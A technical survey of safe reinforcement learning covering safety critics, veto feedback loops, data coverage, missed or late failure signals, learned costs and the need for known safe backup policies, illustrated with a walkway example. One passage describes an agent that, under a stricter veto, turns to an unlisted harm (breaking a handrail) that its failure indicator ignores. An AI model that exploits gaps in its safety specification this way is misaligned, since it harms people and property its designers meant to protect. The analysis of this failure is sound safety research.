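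Theorems usually just assume coverage. *Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage* (2025) assumes coverage of only a single policy when it bounds both reward and constraint violations, but it also assumes that an upper limit on the ratio is known. If Srinivasan and colleagues' coverage assumption is false, the critic's score for an uncovered action can be anything between 0 and 1. The worst-case error σ in Wagener and colleagues' bound can then be close to 1, which makes the bound vacuous.

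A designer can need less coverage by treating everything outside the data as dangerous. Steier (2026), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, describes this pessimism as the way to protect against gaps the learner can't fill. Pessimism only needs data on one good policy, but it confines the agent to what the data already contain.

### How a veto shapes its own data

A safety veto worsens coverage because the agent collects no new data on the actions the veto blocks. Suppose the critic scores hurrying in each cell by the share of hurried crossings so far that ended in a fall. After 20 hurried crossings of a cell, the veto starts blocking any score above 1% and makes the agent creep instead. The true risk of hurrying is 0.4%, so the veto should allow it. But there is a 7.7% chance of at least one fall in the first 20 crossings, which puts the score at 5% or more. The agent then never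 hurries across that cell again, so the score never changes. The chance that this happens in at least one of the ten cells is 55%.

Underestimates of risk do get corrected, but only after the agent falls. If the true risk of falling while hurrying across a cell were 3%, the agent would still have a 54% chance of making its first 20 crossings without a fall. It would then keep hurrying there until it fell.

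*Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (2024) describes the same loop for a cost function learned from feedback. Agents became overly cautious when they kept only the feedback from about the last two rounds of data collection. The paper suggests that they forgot old feedback and then avoided the regions where new feedback would have corrected them.

Learning theorists study a simplified form of this problem called apple tasting, named for the fact that you can only find out whether an apple is good by biting it. Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023), in *Apple Tasting*, consider a learner that sees the true label only for items it accepts, when one of the rules it can choose from is always right. The expected number of mistakes over T rounds either stays constant or grows in proportion to T with full feedback, but can also grow with √T with one-sided feedback. *Self-Directed Apple Tasting*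 (2026) extends the theory to learners that choose the order of the items, again with no feedback after a rejection. Counting mistakes this way gives rejecting a good item the same weight as accepting a bad one, even though accepting an unsafe action can break a robot.

The known remedy is to accept some rejected items at random, as *Active Imitation Learning with Noisy Guidance* (2020) does when deciding whether to ask an expert for help. On the walkway, 100 trial crossings of a blocked cell cause 0.4 falls on average if the cell is sound, and 50 if its plank is rotten and gives way half the time. If the agent stopped testing after the first fall, it would wrongly keep a sound cell blocked 33% of the time.

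False alarms that persist mostly cost reward, not safety. A perfect filter, which Oh and colleagues assume, would avoid them.

### Forgetting, and recording the wrong action

As the agent gets safer, its data contain fewer failures. A memory of the latest million steps, or 2,000 episodes of 500 steps each, contains about 100 failures if 5% of episodes fail, but only two if 0.1% do. With so few examples, the critic may stop recognizing failures and underestimate the risk. Ju and colleagues keep transitions that lead to violations in a separate memory and continue to train on them. This preserves the examples but distorts their frequency. If training drew equally on both memories without correcting for it, the critic would estimate that hurrying fails half the time.

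When the veto overrides a proposed action, it also matters whether the agent records the proposal or the action executed in its place. *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines this for the critic that estimates reward. If that critic is trained on executed actions but used to evaluate the policy's proposals, then every time the veto overrides a proposal, the critic has to evaluate an action it was never trained on. The paper recommends recording the proposals.

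Training on proposed actions would be dangerous for a safety critic that decides which actions to veto. Suppose the agent proposes to hurry, the veto makes it creep instead, and the agent records the safe crossing under "hurry". The critic would learn that hurrying is safe and stop blocking it. A safety critic therefore has to train on executed actions, so it gets no new examples of the actions it blocks.

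### Training on the actions the critic has to judge

*How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* tests a way to fill this gap. In its experiments, a robot arm must pick up an open bag of sweets without spilling them, and the critic works from camera images. The proposed method takes half of the training runs from the task policy whose actions the critic has to evaluate, rather than using only runs from a cautious safety policy, which may never grasp the bag.

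In a test with a deliberately unsafe lift, a filter whose critic had trained only on the safety policy's runs behaved erratically and allowed spills in 20% of trials. Training the critic on mixed data led to steadier motion and fewer violations. In a separate test with the task policy in control, the filter with mixed data prevented all spills in 60 trials, and the robot completed the task in 80% of them. A filter that simply switches to the safety policy also prevented all spills, but the robot completed the task in only 38% of trials.

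The remedy depends on two conditions that an exploring agent may not meet. First, the training runs take place inside a learned model of the environment, so reckless actions do no real harm, but the model's errors carry over to the critic. Second, the task policy is fixed in advance. If it were still learning, each update would move its actions away from those in the data. The paper offers no formal guarantee.

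### Critics that estimate their own uncertainty

Another approach is to estimate how well the data support each of the critic's scores. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) note in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* that learned filters can confidently rate unfamiliar, risky situations as safe. Their filter therefore treats high uncertainty as a hazard and steers the robot away from both known failures and situations that its model can't predict.

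Shithil and Liu (2026) use this idea in *SEVI* while a robot learns on real hardware. For each proposed action, their critic outputs a predicted risk and a variance meant to be large where the critic has seen little evidence. If either exceeds its threshold, a recovery policy trained on human demonstrations takes over. In two simulated tasks and one real task (plugging in a USB connector), this led to 13% to 57% fewer unsafe events than an earlier method that used a recovery policy but ignored uncertainty. Shithil and Liu state that the method doesn't guarantee zero violations.

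The weak point is the variance, which is itself the output of a neural network. Training penalises the network for making wrong predictions with low variance, but only on recorded transitions, so nothing forces the variance to be high where there are no records.

Bethell and colleagues instead use uncertainty during training to set how pessimistic the critic should be, and they double the weight of that uncertainty where the predicted cost is above average. Where uncertainty is highest, they train the critic on artificial targets interpolated from nearby states and actions where uncertainty is low. Leaving out interpolation raised the mean cost on all six tasks, from 6.3 to 8.0 on one car task, for example. Even with interpolation, the mean cost exceeded the task's limit on four of the six. Interpolation also assumes that risk varies smoothly, so it would assign a low risk to a rotten plank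 between two sound ones.

*Towards Safe World Models* (2026) notes that the benefit of an uncertainty estimate depends on whether it captures errors that matter for the decision. A critic may assign high uncertainty to a harmless change of lighting and low uncertainty to a worn cable. Blocking uncertain actions also strengthens the veto's feedback loop, because the agent doesn't gain experience with the unfamiliar actions it avoids.

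### Thresholds with a statistical guarantee

Conformal calibration can set a threshold without assuming that the critic's risk scores are accurate. Suppose a designer has 99 recorded failures and sets the veto threshold just below the fifth-lowest of their scores. If a new failure is statistically like the recorded ones, its score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so the veto misses it with probability at most 5%. For 1%, the threshold has to be below all 99 scores. The guarantee limits the share of failures that the veto misses, not the failure probability per episode.

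A poor critic then causes false alarms. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) studies filters that work on a compressed version of the camera image. If the compression gives a safe state and an unsafe one the same code, no filter threshold can accept one and reject the other.

The guarantee also needs exchangeability, meaning that new cases and calibration cases could be swapped without changing the statistics. *When World Models Lie* (2026) warns that filtering can break this condition if the calibration runs contain no recovery actions, because a filtered robot takes those actions and reaches different states. A learning agent also breaks the condition with each update, and training for reward pushes the agent towards the failures that the threshold lets through.

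### What a designer can check

Coverage is easy to check in a small discrete problem. One version of the critic in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* is a table with an entry for each combination of grid cell, routine (there are four) and whether school is in session. The larger map has 14,792 entries, all starting at 0.5. A designer can keep a visit count for each entry to see which ones have no data. The counts also give an upper bound on the risk. If 100 hurried crossings of a cell produce no falls, the designer can be 95% confident that the risk of a fall on such a crossing is at most 3%.

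The neural version of the same critic returns a number for every input, including inputs the agent has never encountered. Counting how often the agent has tried each action in each state is impractical in larger problems. The robot arm with the bag of sweets moves in six continuous dimensions and can open or close its gripper. Even with only ten values per dimension, it has two million possible actions in every state, and the states are images.

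The designer therefore has to rely on proxies for coverage. Steier recommends estimating density ratios, which compare how often the new policy and the data visit a region, and leverage scores, which measure how poorly the recorded features support a prediction. If coverage looks poor, the designer should hold back the policy and collect more data. A good result doesn't limit the critic's error, because an unsafe state, such as standing on a rotten plank, looks as well covered as a safe one with the same recorded features. *Towards Safe World Models* suggests a more direct test, which compares the critic's uncertainty in harmless unfamiliar states with its uncertainty just before a violation. This test requires recorded violations, which are scarce when the veto is effective.

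## A failure signal that is correct, prompt and complete

Even perfect coverage doesn't help if the failure indicators in the data are wrong. Every theorem so far bounds the probability of the event the indicator marks, and the designer must ensure that this event is the harm that matters. The signal must therefore be correct (it flags every failure and nothing else), prompt (it arrives when the failure happens) and complete (it covers every kind of harm).

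### What each method has to be told

Bharadhwaj et al. and Srinivasan et al. require only the failure indicator. Srinivasan et al. argue that a person can easily recognise a fallen robot or a dropped object, even when nobody could specify in advance which conditions lead to it. However, the agent then learns about a danger only by failing.

Wagener and colleagues assume that the designer knows every unsafe state, but not how the environment moves between states. The designer can therefore use a cost that rises as the robot approaches the unsafe region, as in the paper's experiments. Constrained policy optimization also accepts a graded cost at every step, so the agent can receive a signal of danger before a failure occurs.

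The method in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) requires the engineer to supply a function that can classify any state as safe or unsafe. The agent learns a model of the environment, simulates ten steps ahead, and trains with a large penalty for every simulated state the function classifies as unsafe. It can therefore learn to avoid states it has never visited. On four simulated robot tasks, it earned similar or better rewards than several agents without such a model, including SQRL, with a fraction of the violations. The same algorithm without the penalty committed more violations, so the model alone doesn't explain the result.

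Such a function defines what counts as a fall, but it doesn't identify the planks that will cause one. The agent's model has to learn from data to predict that a rotten plank will break.

In *Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* (Bennett, Misra and Kallus, 2022), the algorithm obtains safety labels before the agent acts. Between episodes, a person judges whether an action would be safe in a state the agent has visited, even if the agent has never tried that action there. The algorithm keeps every candidate safety rule that agrees with the labels so far. Apart from one policy that the designer already knows is safe, it uses only policies whose every action is safe under all of these rules, so the agent never takes an unsafe action during training. Bharadhwaj and colleagues' claim that zero failures are impossible with a binary signal applies to signals that arrive only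 after a failure.

The proof requires the true rule to be among the candidates and every label to be correct. Suppose a plank is safe as long as its dampness, on a scale from 0 to 10, is below 5, but the agent doesn't know this limit. If the person wrongly labels a plank with dampness 8 as safe, the algorithm discards every rule with a limit below 8, including the true one.

Bennett and colleagues also show why yes-or-no labels give less information than numbers. If planks are labelled "safe" at dampness 3 and "unsafe" at dampness 7, the limit could be anywhere in between. If an inspector instead reports a strength margin of 4 at dampness 1 and 2 at dampness 3, and the margin falls in a straight line, it reaches zero at 5. The agent then knows the limit without anyone testing an unsafe plank.

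### Failures that go unrecorded

Suppose that every fall ends the episode, but the detector randomly misses a fraction m of falls and records a 0 for them. The average recorded indicator in a fallen state is then 1 − m instead of 1. The Bellman equation carries this value back to earlier states, where the indicator is 0 and adds nothing, so every score shrinks by the same factor:

Q_recorded(s, a) = (1 − m) · Q_C(s, a)

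With m = 25%, a critic trained perfectly on unlimited data estimates the risk of hurrying all the way across the walkway at 2.9% instead of the true 3.9%. A veto threshold of τ then allows actions with a true risk of up to τ/(1 − m). The theorems' bounds need the same correction, so a proven limit of 3% on recorded failures allows a true failure probability of up to 4%.

In the method of Bharadhwaj and colleagues, missed failures also raise the threshold τ, because the agent calculates it from the recorded failure rate F. Suppose χ is 3%, γ is 0.99 and the agent fails in 4% of episodes. With correct records, τ is −0.0001 and the veto rejects every action. If the detector misses half the failures, F is 2% and τ is +0.0001. Some actions can now pass, and the critic's scores for them are half what they should be.

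Random misses matter less if the episode continues after a missed fall. If the robot stays on the ground and the detector misses the fall with independent probability m at each step, the critic's value for the fallen state is (1 − m)/(1 − γm). This is 0.99 even if the detector misses half the time.

Missed failures are much worse when they are concentrated in one place. Suppose a camera doesn't cover the seventh cell, where the plank is rotten and hurrying ends in a fall half the time. If creeping is the backup policy, the critic scores hurrying at zero there and at 0.4% in every other cell, so the most dangerous cell gets the lowest risk score.

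False alarms don't invalidate the bound, because a detector that flags every real failure raises a flag at least as often as a failure occurs. But they accumulate over an episode. A detector with a 0.1% chance of a false alarm at each step would flag 39% of 500-step episodes even if nothing went wrong, and an agent that relies on it may stop doing anything useful. In *Cross-entropy optimization with prioritized constraints* (2026), a planner that received noisy distances to the constraint limits stopped short of its goal to avoid unsafe regions that didn't exist.

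False alarms can also make real hazards harder to identify. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) tested a language-model agent that infers safety rules from one-bit warnings in five small grid worlds. In two of them, even a 50% false-alarm rate did not affect its performance. In a box-pushing task, its score on a hidden performance measure fell from 43 to 35 at rates of 10% and above, as the agent settled on a policy that still made some irreversible pushes.

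### Failures recorded only after the episode

Some damage is discovered only later. Suppose that hurrying never causes a fall, but each hurried crossing of a cell has a 0.4% chance of cracking a joint, and nobody notices the crack until an inspection at the end of the walk. The inspection result becomes the failure indicator for the final state.

If the recorded state includes a sign of the crack, such as a strain reading, the Bellman equation still works. The cracked state leads to a failure signal of 1 at the inspection, and the critic propagates that risk to earlier states as usual. If the state contains only the cell number, the critic receives the same input whether or not the joint has cracked.

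Suppose the recorded agent hurried across each cell with probability one half, so that 2.0% of its walks ended with a cracked joint. In the ninth cell, the training target for both hurrying and creeping is the average score in the tenth cell, so both actions score 2.0%. The same happens in every earlier cell. Hurrying scores higher than creeping (2.2% against 1.8%) only in the tenth cell, just before the inspection.

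The critic correctly estimates the average risk of a whole walk but assigns the same risk to every action in nine of the ten cells. A veto based on advantages would let the agent hurry across all nine, with a true risk of 3.5%. More data of the same kind wouldn't help, but comparing whole walks would show that each hurried crossing adds about 0.4 percentage points to the risk.

Late reports can also loosen Bharadhwaj and colleagues' veto threshold, τ. If an epoch ends before any inspection results arrive, F is zero and τ takes its highest value.

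*TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2025) learns a cost for each step from labels on whole episodes or their opening parts. Each label shows only whether the agent has stayed within acceptable limits so far. A neural network keeps a running summary of the earlier steps and assigns each step a factor between 0 and 1. The product of these factors is the predicted probability that no violation has happened yet, and the negative logarithm of each factor is the cost of that step. The summary can include information that the current state lacks, such as how often the agent has hurried.

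Low and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots with a hidden cost limit of 25. With labels every 20 steps in 1,000 episodes, the half-cheetah's average cost was 21.3. With one label at the end of each of 5,000 episodes, its average cost was 50.8, though results varied widely between runs. Average cost exceeded the limit on two of the four tasks tested with end-of-episode labels.

They also flipped labels at random, again with 1,000 labelled episodes. Average cost was within the limit on all four tasks when the labels were correct, but exceeded it on three when 20% were wrong. The worst case was a one-legged hopping robot, whose cost rose from 18.0 to 49.0. Average reward fell on all four tasks. Low and colleagues describe the method as robust to moderate noise, which fits three of the tasks, but the hopping robot exceeded the limit with only 5% of labels wrong. They don't claim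 any guarantee during training.

### Costs learned from comparisons

People often find it easier to say which of two episodes was safer than to score either one. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to turn such comparisons into costs, assumes that the larger the difference in cost between two episodes, the more likely a person is to prefer the lower-cost one. Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, point out that a model trained this way can rank episodes correctly and still get the size of the costs wrong. One collision often leads to more, so a few episodes have very high costs, which the model tends to underestimate.

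For example, if nine episodes each have a safety cost of 10 and a tenth has a cost of 200, the average is 29. A model that estimates the tenth episode's cost at 40 still ranks it as the worst, but puts the average at 13. If the average must stay below 25, the agent would appear to satisfy the constraint when it doesn't.

Li, Ruan and Geng found this pattern in three simulated navigation tasks, with results averaged over five random seeds. Agents trained with the standard model had true costs of 27.0, 41.9 and 50.8, against limits of 20, 35 and 40. Agents trained on the true cost ended within two units of each limit. They then trained the model to place episodes labelled unsafe a set margin above the limit, and the true costs fell to 18.5, 34.9 and 37.5. Too large a margin made the agents overly cautious.

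The method from *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* erred in the other direction. On the third task, its cost was only 4.3, but its reward was negative. A learned cost can therefore be wrong in either direction, and a designer who sees only the learned cost can't tell which. Li, Ruan and Geng also assume that people's labels contain no mistakes.

### Kinds of failure nobody specified

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes a robot that knocks over a vase while moving a box across a room, because the vase is in the way. A designer who thinks of the vase can add a penalty for breaking it, but listing every possible disruption may not be feasible.

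If the indicator doesn't cover broken vases, it is 0 in every state with a broken vase. The Bellman equation then assigns zero risk to breaking a vase, as long as no listed failure follows. With unlimited data and no sampling error, the critic can be exact by this definition and the theorem still holds, but its guarantee doesn't cover broken vases.

A stricter veto can make unlisted harm more likely. Suppose the agent on the walkway can also hurry by leaning on a handrail, which keeps it from ever falling but breaks the rail on 10% of those walks. If the indicator covers only falls, leaning on the rail has a risk score of zero. Lowering τ then stops the agent from hurrying without the rail, so leaning on it is the fastest option left.

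Amodei and colleagues discuss a more general penalty for changing the environment, which wouldn't require a list of vases. But an agent penalised for any difference from the starting state would also resist changes made by other people or by nature. Comparing the outcome with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing avoids this, but requires a definition of "doing nothing". A robot carrying a heavy box could do damage if it suddenly stopped all effort.

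A written rule can also be wrong about the harms it does list. Low and colleagues give the example of a car leaving its lane, which may be acceptable at low speed to avoid a pothole, but not at high speed on a clear road.

People who review episodes can mark a failure that nobody anticipated, such as a broken vase, but only after it happens. A written specification can cover a danger before the first failure if its writer thought of it. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (2026) uses a written description of the safety constraint because its training data contain no unsafe examples.

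### What an audit can find

A designer can estimate how many failures the detector misses by having people review a random sample of episodes recorded as safe. If they find no failures in 300 such episodes, the rate of missed failures is at most about 1%, at 95% confidence. But if the recorded failure rate is also 1%, the detector may still be missing half of all failures. Showing that it misses at most 10% of failures would take about 2,700 reviewed episodes with no missed failures.

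Staging failures is an easier way to test the detector. If it catches all 30 staged falls, the designer can be 95% confident that it misses at most 10% of falls like these. Real falls may look different, especially those that a new policy causes.

Agreement between labellers gives another estimate of how many failures were missed. Suppose two people independently review the same episodes and each marks 40 failures, 32 of which are the same. Each has found 80% of the other's failures, which suggests a total of about 50. Together they have marked 48, so about two are missing. This estimate is too low if some failures are hard for both people to see. If the episodes also included 20 cracked joints that don't show up on video, the counts would not change.

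Low and colleagues had a human annotator label falls for training and then judge the trained agents without knowing which method produced each run. The blinding prevents favouritism, but not mistakes that affect both rounds of labelling.

An audit cannot show that the definition of failure is complete. Even if reviewers look for anything that seems wrong instead of working from a list, they may not recognise a harm they see, and the sample cannot be used to bound how much harm the recordings miss.

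## A safe policy or region to start from

Even a perfect failure signal can't show whether an action is safe until someone has tried it. Theorems about safe exploration therefore assume some prior safety knowledge, usually a policy or a set of states that the designer knows to be safe.

### Two walkways that differ in one untried action

Suppose a long plank leads from the start of the walkway straight to the far end. On walkway A the plank is sound, and using it earns one extra unit of reward per walk. On walkway B, which is otherwise identical, the plank breaks under the agent.

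A learner's observations have the same probability on both walkways until it first steps on the plank, so the probability p that it ever does is also the same on both. On B, stepping on the plank is a failure, so a learner with at least a 1 − δ chance of getting through training on B without failing must have p ≤ δ. On A, the same learner has at least a 1 − δ chance of never using the plank, however long training lasts. With δ = 5%, it gives up at least 950 units of reward on average over 1,000 walks.

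A critic doesn't help, because its training records are the same on both walkways, so it gives the plank the same score on each. If that score is low, the agent falls on B, and if it is high, the agent never uses the plank on A.

The argument still holds if the agent knows that creeping is safe. To do better, it needs either a tolerance for failure or a safe way to learn about the plank, such as from a mentor. With a tolerance of χ = 2%, it can step on the plank on 2% of its walks. It then takes 50 walks on average to discover the shortcut on A or to fall on B.

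Sridharan and Yoo (2024), in *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints*, study how a learner can get such information safely. Their learner starts with some actions it knows to be safe. Like the algorithm of Bennett and colleagues, it then takes only actions that are safe under every candidate rule consistent with its observations. Suppose the agent knows that the plank bends in proportion to its load and breaks at 10 cm. If a 10 kg weight bends it by 1 cm, an 80 kg robot will bend it by 8 cm and can cross. But if the remaining rules include both A and B, and no safe test tells them apart, the agent can't use the plank. Sridharan and Yoo prove that when safe actions reveal too little, no safe algorithm can learn to do as well as the best safe action.

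Learning without violations is impossible if the learner knows no safe action to begin with. Suppose the agent must start by choosing one of two planks, and exactly one of them is rotten. Whatever rule it uses to choose, its first step fails with probability at least one half for at least one choice of which plank is rotten.

### Zero violations and bounded violations

Regret is the total reward a learner loses over all episodes compared with the best safe policy. If regret grows in proportion to the number of episodes, the average loss per episode does not shrink to zero. *Safe Learning in Tree-Form Sequential Decision Making* (Bernasconi, Cacciamani and colleagues, 2022) proves that such growth is in general unavoidable for an algorithm that, with high probability, keeps expected cost within a limit in every episode. It also proves that regret can grow more slowly if the learner knows a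 strictly safe strategy, one whose expected cost is below the limit by some margin.

*Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) had already proved a similar positive result for constrained Markov decision processes with unknown transition probabilities. The algorithm is given a strictly safe policy and that policy's expected cost c⁰, which is below the limit χ. It makes a cautious estimate of every policy's cost by estimating the cost from data and adding a large allowance for uncertainty. At first it runs only the safe policy. Once the cautious estimate for that policy drops below the midpoint between c⁰ and χ, the algorithm considers every policy whose cautious estimate is at most χ and picks the one with the highest optimistic estimate of reward.

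With probability at least 1 − δ, every policy the algorithm uses stays within the limit χ, and regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of episodes. Liu and colleagues call this zero constraint violation, though it allows failures up to the limit. If χ = 2%, an agent that falls on 2% of its walks has zero violation. The two-walkway argument doesn't apply to this result because it concerned an agent that must never fall.

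Liu and colleagues prove a weaker result for a learner that knows a strictly safe policy exists and knows its cost, but doesn't know which policy it is. Total violation stays below a constant however long training lasts, but the constant can be huge. Their algorithm tightens the limit by a margin that shrinks over time, and at first the margin is so large that no policy can satisfy the tightened limit. The theorem puts no useful bound on failures during that period. For the ten-cell walkway with χ = 2% and c⁰ = 0, the period lasts about 86 billion walks, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

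The total can also hide unsafe episodes, because safe episodes offset unsafe ones. An agent that falls on 4% of its odd-numbered walks and never on the others has a total violation of zero at χ = 2%. Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, count only the excess in episodes that break the limit. They prove that this stricter total grows more slowly than the number of episodes for a new version of a common type of algorithm. Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, keep the stricter total below a constant. Their algorithm uses a fixed number of episodes to find a strictly safe policy, and may break the limit while it searches.

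Newer results haven't removed the need for prior knowledge. *Data-Dependent Regret Bounds for Constrained MABs* (2025), which covers single-state problems, still assumes the learner knows a strictly safe strategy and its cost, so it can explore in the early rounds without breaking the constraints.

### How the safety margin sets the pace

The safety margin, χ − c⁰, limits how much the agent can explore. Suppose the agent knows nothing about a new behaviour and has to assume that it always ends in a fall. The agent can still try the behaviour on a share q of its walks and use the safe policy on the others, as long as q + (1 − q)·c⁰ ≤ χ. With χ = 2% and a safe policy that never fails, it can try the new behaviour on one walk in 50. If the safe policy fails 1.9% of the time, that drops to one walk in 981. If the safe policy fails 2% of the time, the agent can't explore at all.

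It takes about 300 trials without a fall to show, with 95% confidence, that a new behaviour's risk of a fall is at most 1%. This takes 15,000 walks if the agent tries the behaviour once every 50 walks, and about 294,000 if it tries it once every 981. After that, the agent can use the behaviour every time.

Stradi and colleagues use this kind of mixing in their algorithm for the case where the safe policy is known. In each episode, the algorithm randomises between a more ambitious policy and the safe one, with probabilities that account for uncertainty about costs. They also prove that a dependence on the margin is unavoidable, even for algorithms allowed some violation.

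The margin affects the algorithm of Liu and colleagues even more, because its cautious estimate for the safe policy must be accurate to within half the margin. Halving a statistical error takes four times as much data. On the walkway with χ = 2%, δ = 5% and a planned trillion walks, their allowance for uncertainty would keep the agent creeping for about 600 billion walks. That number is so large mostly because the allowance uses a formula that has to cover every environment of the same size.

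Some of the slowness is unavoidable. *Contextual Bandits with Stage-wise Constraints* (2024) proves a lower bound on regret that grows with (1 − r₀)/(χ − c⁰)², where r₀ is the reward of the known safe action. When the safe action earns at most half of the possible reward and the margin χ − c⁰ is about 1/√T or smaller, regret over T rounds grows at least linearly in T. A margin of 0.1 percentage points would therefore rule out useful learning in runs of up to roughly a million rounds. It is an open question whether the square in the bound is the best possible.

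### Where the critic theorems put this knowledge

None of the critic-based theorems avoids the need for prior knowledge, but they assume it in different places.

| Theorem | Safety knowledge it starts from | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Wagener and colleagues | A backup policy with low risk from the starting state | The backup policy's risk goes straight into the bound |
| Goodall and Belardinelli | A backup policy with a risk below χ | The agent may exceed χ before the main policy acts |
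| Bharadhwaj and colleagues | A policy close enough to the tolerance that one small update can meet it | The update may have no solution |
| Srinivasan and colleagues | A practice environment where failures do little harm | The critic has to learn from failures in the real task |
| Oh and colleagues | Starting states from which the agent can stay safe forever | No filter can prevent every failure |

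For example, suppose an untrained policy falls in 30% of episodes and the tolerance is 3%. The theorem of Bharadhwaj and colleagues covers only updates that bring the predicted rate down to 3%, and a small KL limit may not allow a change that large. If it doesn't, the guarantee won't apply until the failure rate has come down, and the agent falls most often before then.

### Whether doing nothing is a safe policy

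Stradi and colleagues defend the assumption of a known safe policy by pointing out that many applications have a "do-nothing" policy that breaks no constraint. This argument is convincing when only actions can cause harm. An advertising agent that places no bids can't exhaust its budget, and a recommendation system that shows nothing can't offend anyone. In such cases c⁰ is zero, so the margin is as large as possible.

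The assumption of a safe starting policy or region is much less convincing for a machine that needs active control to stay safe. A drone can safely do nothing only while it is on the ground, and a car that stops in a fast lane may cause a crash. In *SafeExplorer*, Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026) recorded states in which a simulated two-legged walker had just begun to lose its balance. Without a recovery controller, 88% to 97% of these states led to a fall within about 15 to 20 steps.

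A policy that is safe from the start of an episode may not be safe if it takes over partway through. Liu and colleagues' learner chooses one policy for a whole episode, so keeping the drone on the ground would satisfy their assumption. An agent that hands over control in mid-flight needs a policy that can land or hover from wherever the drone is. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) calls it restrictive to assume, as an earlier method does, that an emergency stop is available in every state.

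### Policies learned in advance

When doing nothing isn't safe, a designer can first train a cautious policy in a simulator or on recorded data. Wendl and colleagues call this a policy prior and use it as the backup in their algorithm, SOOPER. They assume that the prior meets the cost limit under every model of the environment that the designer considers possible. They also assume that its expected cost from every state is no higher than that of the best policy that meets the limit, which is much stronger than assuming the prior is safe from the start.

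Before each action, SOOPER adds the cost so far in the episode to a pessimistic forecast of the cost of taking that action and then following the prior. If the total reaches the limit, the prior takes over. The learner trains in simulated episodes that end at this handover, with a final reward equal to a pessimistic estimate of the reward the prior would go on to collect. Avoiding the handover therefore benefits the learner only when it can collect more reward than the prior.

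Theorem 1 states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every episode's policy keeps its expected cost within the limit. The rule achieves this if the environment and policies are deterministic, because each forecast includes the cost so far, but it doesn't work for a rare failure that has no cost until it happens. Suppose the prior creeps, the limit is 2% and the model is exact. The cost so far is always zero before a fall, so the rule acts as a fixed threshold and lets the agent run a total risk of 3.9%, as with the earlier critic that predicts creeping. A steep but continuous cost near the edge would give the same result, so the theorem's smoothness assumptions don't rule this case out. The rule would also have to subtract the risks the agent has already taken, as Goodall and Belardinelli suggest.

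Wendl and colleagues trained priors with the wrong dynamics for five simulated tasks and then continued training with the correct dynamics. SOOPER met the cost limit throughout training on all five. They also trained a small, real remote-controlled race car to reach a goal behind three tyres, starting from a prior learned in a simulator. Over five repetitions, its average cost stayed within the limit throughout training, and its final reward was about twice the prior's. This is good evidence that a cautious prior from a simulator can still work on real hardware, but averages over five repetitions can't show how often a rare failure would occur.

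### When a backup policy is worse than none

A learned backup policy usually learns by failing, and Daneshmand and colleagues include these failures in their results. In SafeExplorer, a recovery policy takes over whenever the robot's height and tilt leave a region around its normal upright pose. Apart from some imitation of successful recoveries, the main policy trains only on actions it chose itself. The table compares SafeExplorer's average number of falls over ten seeds with that of PPO, the standard algorithm without a recovery policy.

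| Simulated robot | Falls with PPO | Falls with SafeExplorer | Falls while training the recovery policy | Reduction, main training only | Reduction, all falls counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 3,899 | 15 | 168 | 255× | 21.3× |
| Ant | 37,600 | 866 | 17,723 | 43× | 2.0× |
| Go1 quadruped | 17,458 | 830 | 5,469 | 21× | 2.8× |

For the ant, most of the falls moved to an earlier phase. This still helps if the recovery policy trains in a simulator or a protective rig, or if many later runs share it. If 40 runs shared the same recovery policies, the reductions would be 200-fold, 29-fold and 18-fold. The paper's theorems concern learning and reward, and none bounds the number of falls.

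A poor recovery policy can cause more falls than having none. On the two-legged walker, Daneshmand and colleagues compared three recovery policies with different catch rates, keeping everything else the same. The catch rate is the share of states at the edge of a fall from which the policy brings the robot back to the safe region. With PPO alone, the walker fell about 38,000 times. With a 97% catch rate, it fell about 9,600 times but earned 25% less reward. With catch rates of 72% and 58%, it fell about 120,000 and 116,000 times, roughly three times as often as with PPO alone. In both of these cases it hardly learned to walk, which probably explains why it kept falling.

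A good recovery policy also has to take over in time. With an earlier version of the trigger rule, which measured height and tilt differently, even the 97% policy reduced falls by at most 13%. Across the runs with that rule, 61% of falls happened in episodes where the trigger never fired.

Daneshmand and colleagues recommend measuring the catch rate before the main training begins. They let an unassisted walker stumble, saved 200 states in which it crossed the trigger, and started each candidate policy from those states. The test takes little effort, and it predicted the outcome of training when the recovery policy's own training reward didn't. However, they compared only three recovery policies on one robot, so the catch rate below which recovery becomes harmful could be anywhere between 72% and 97%. With 200 states, a measured rate of 97% is compatible with a true rate of about 94%.

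### Testing a starting policy

A fixed policy is much easier to test than a learner. About 300 independent episodes without a failure are enough to show that its failure probability is at most 1%, and about 3,000 are enough for 0.1%. The result holds as long as the environment and the starting states don't change.

A learner needs a new test after every update. Showing that 100 successive policies each meet the 1% failure limit, with 95% confidence for all of them together, would take about 76,000 failure-free episodes in total.

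Liu and colleagues describe a way to measure the safety margin when the learner knows that its policy is strictly safe but not how safe. The learner runs the policy until the gap between the limit, χ, and the measured cost is at least three times the statistical error. The number of runs grows with 1/(χ − c⁰)², where c⁰ is the policy's actual cost, so a policy that is barely safe takes the longest to test. The procedure doesn't establish that the policy is safe. If the designer is wrong and the policy fails 10% of the time, 300 test runs will produce about 30 real failures.

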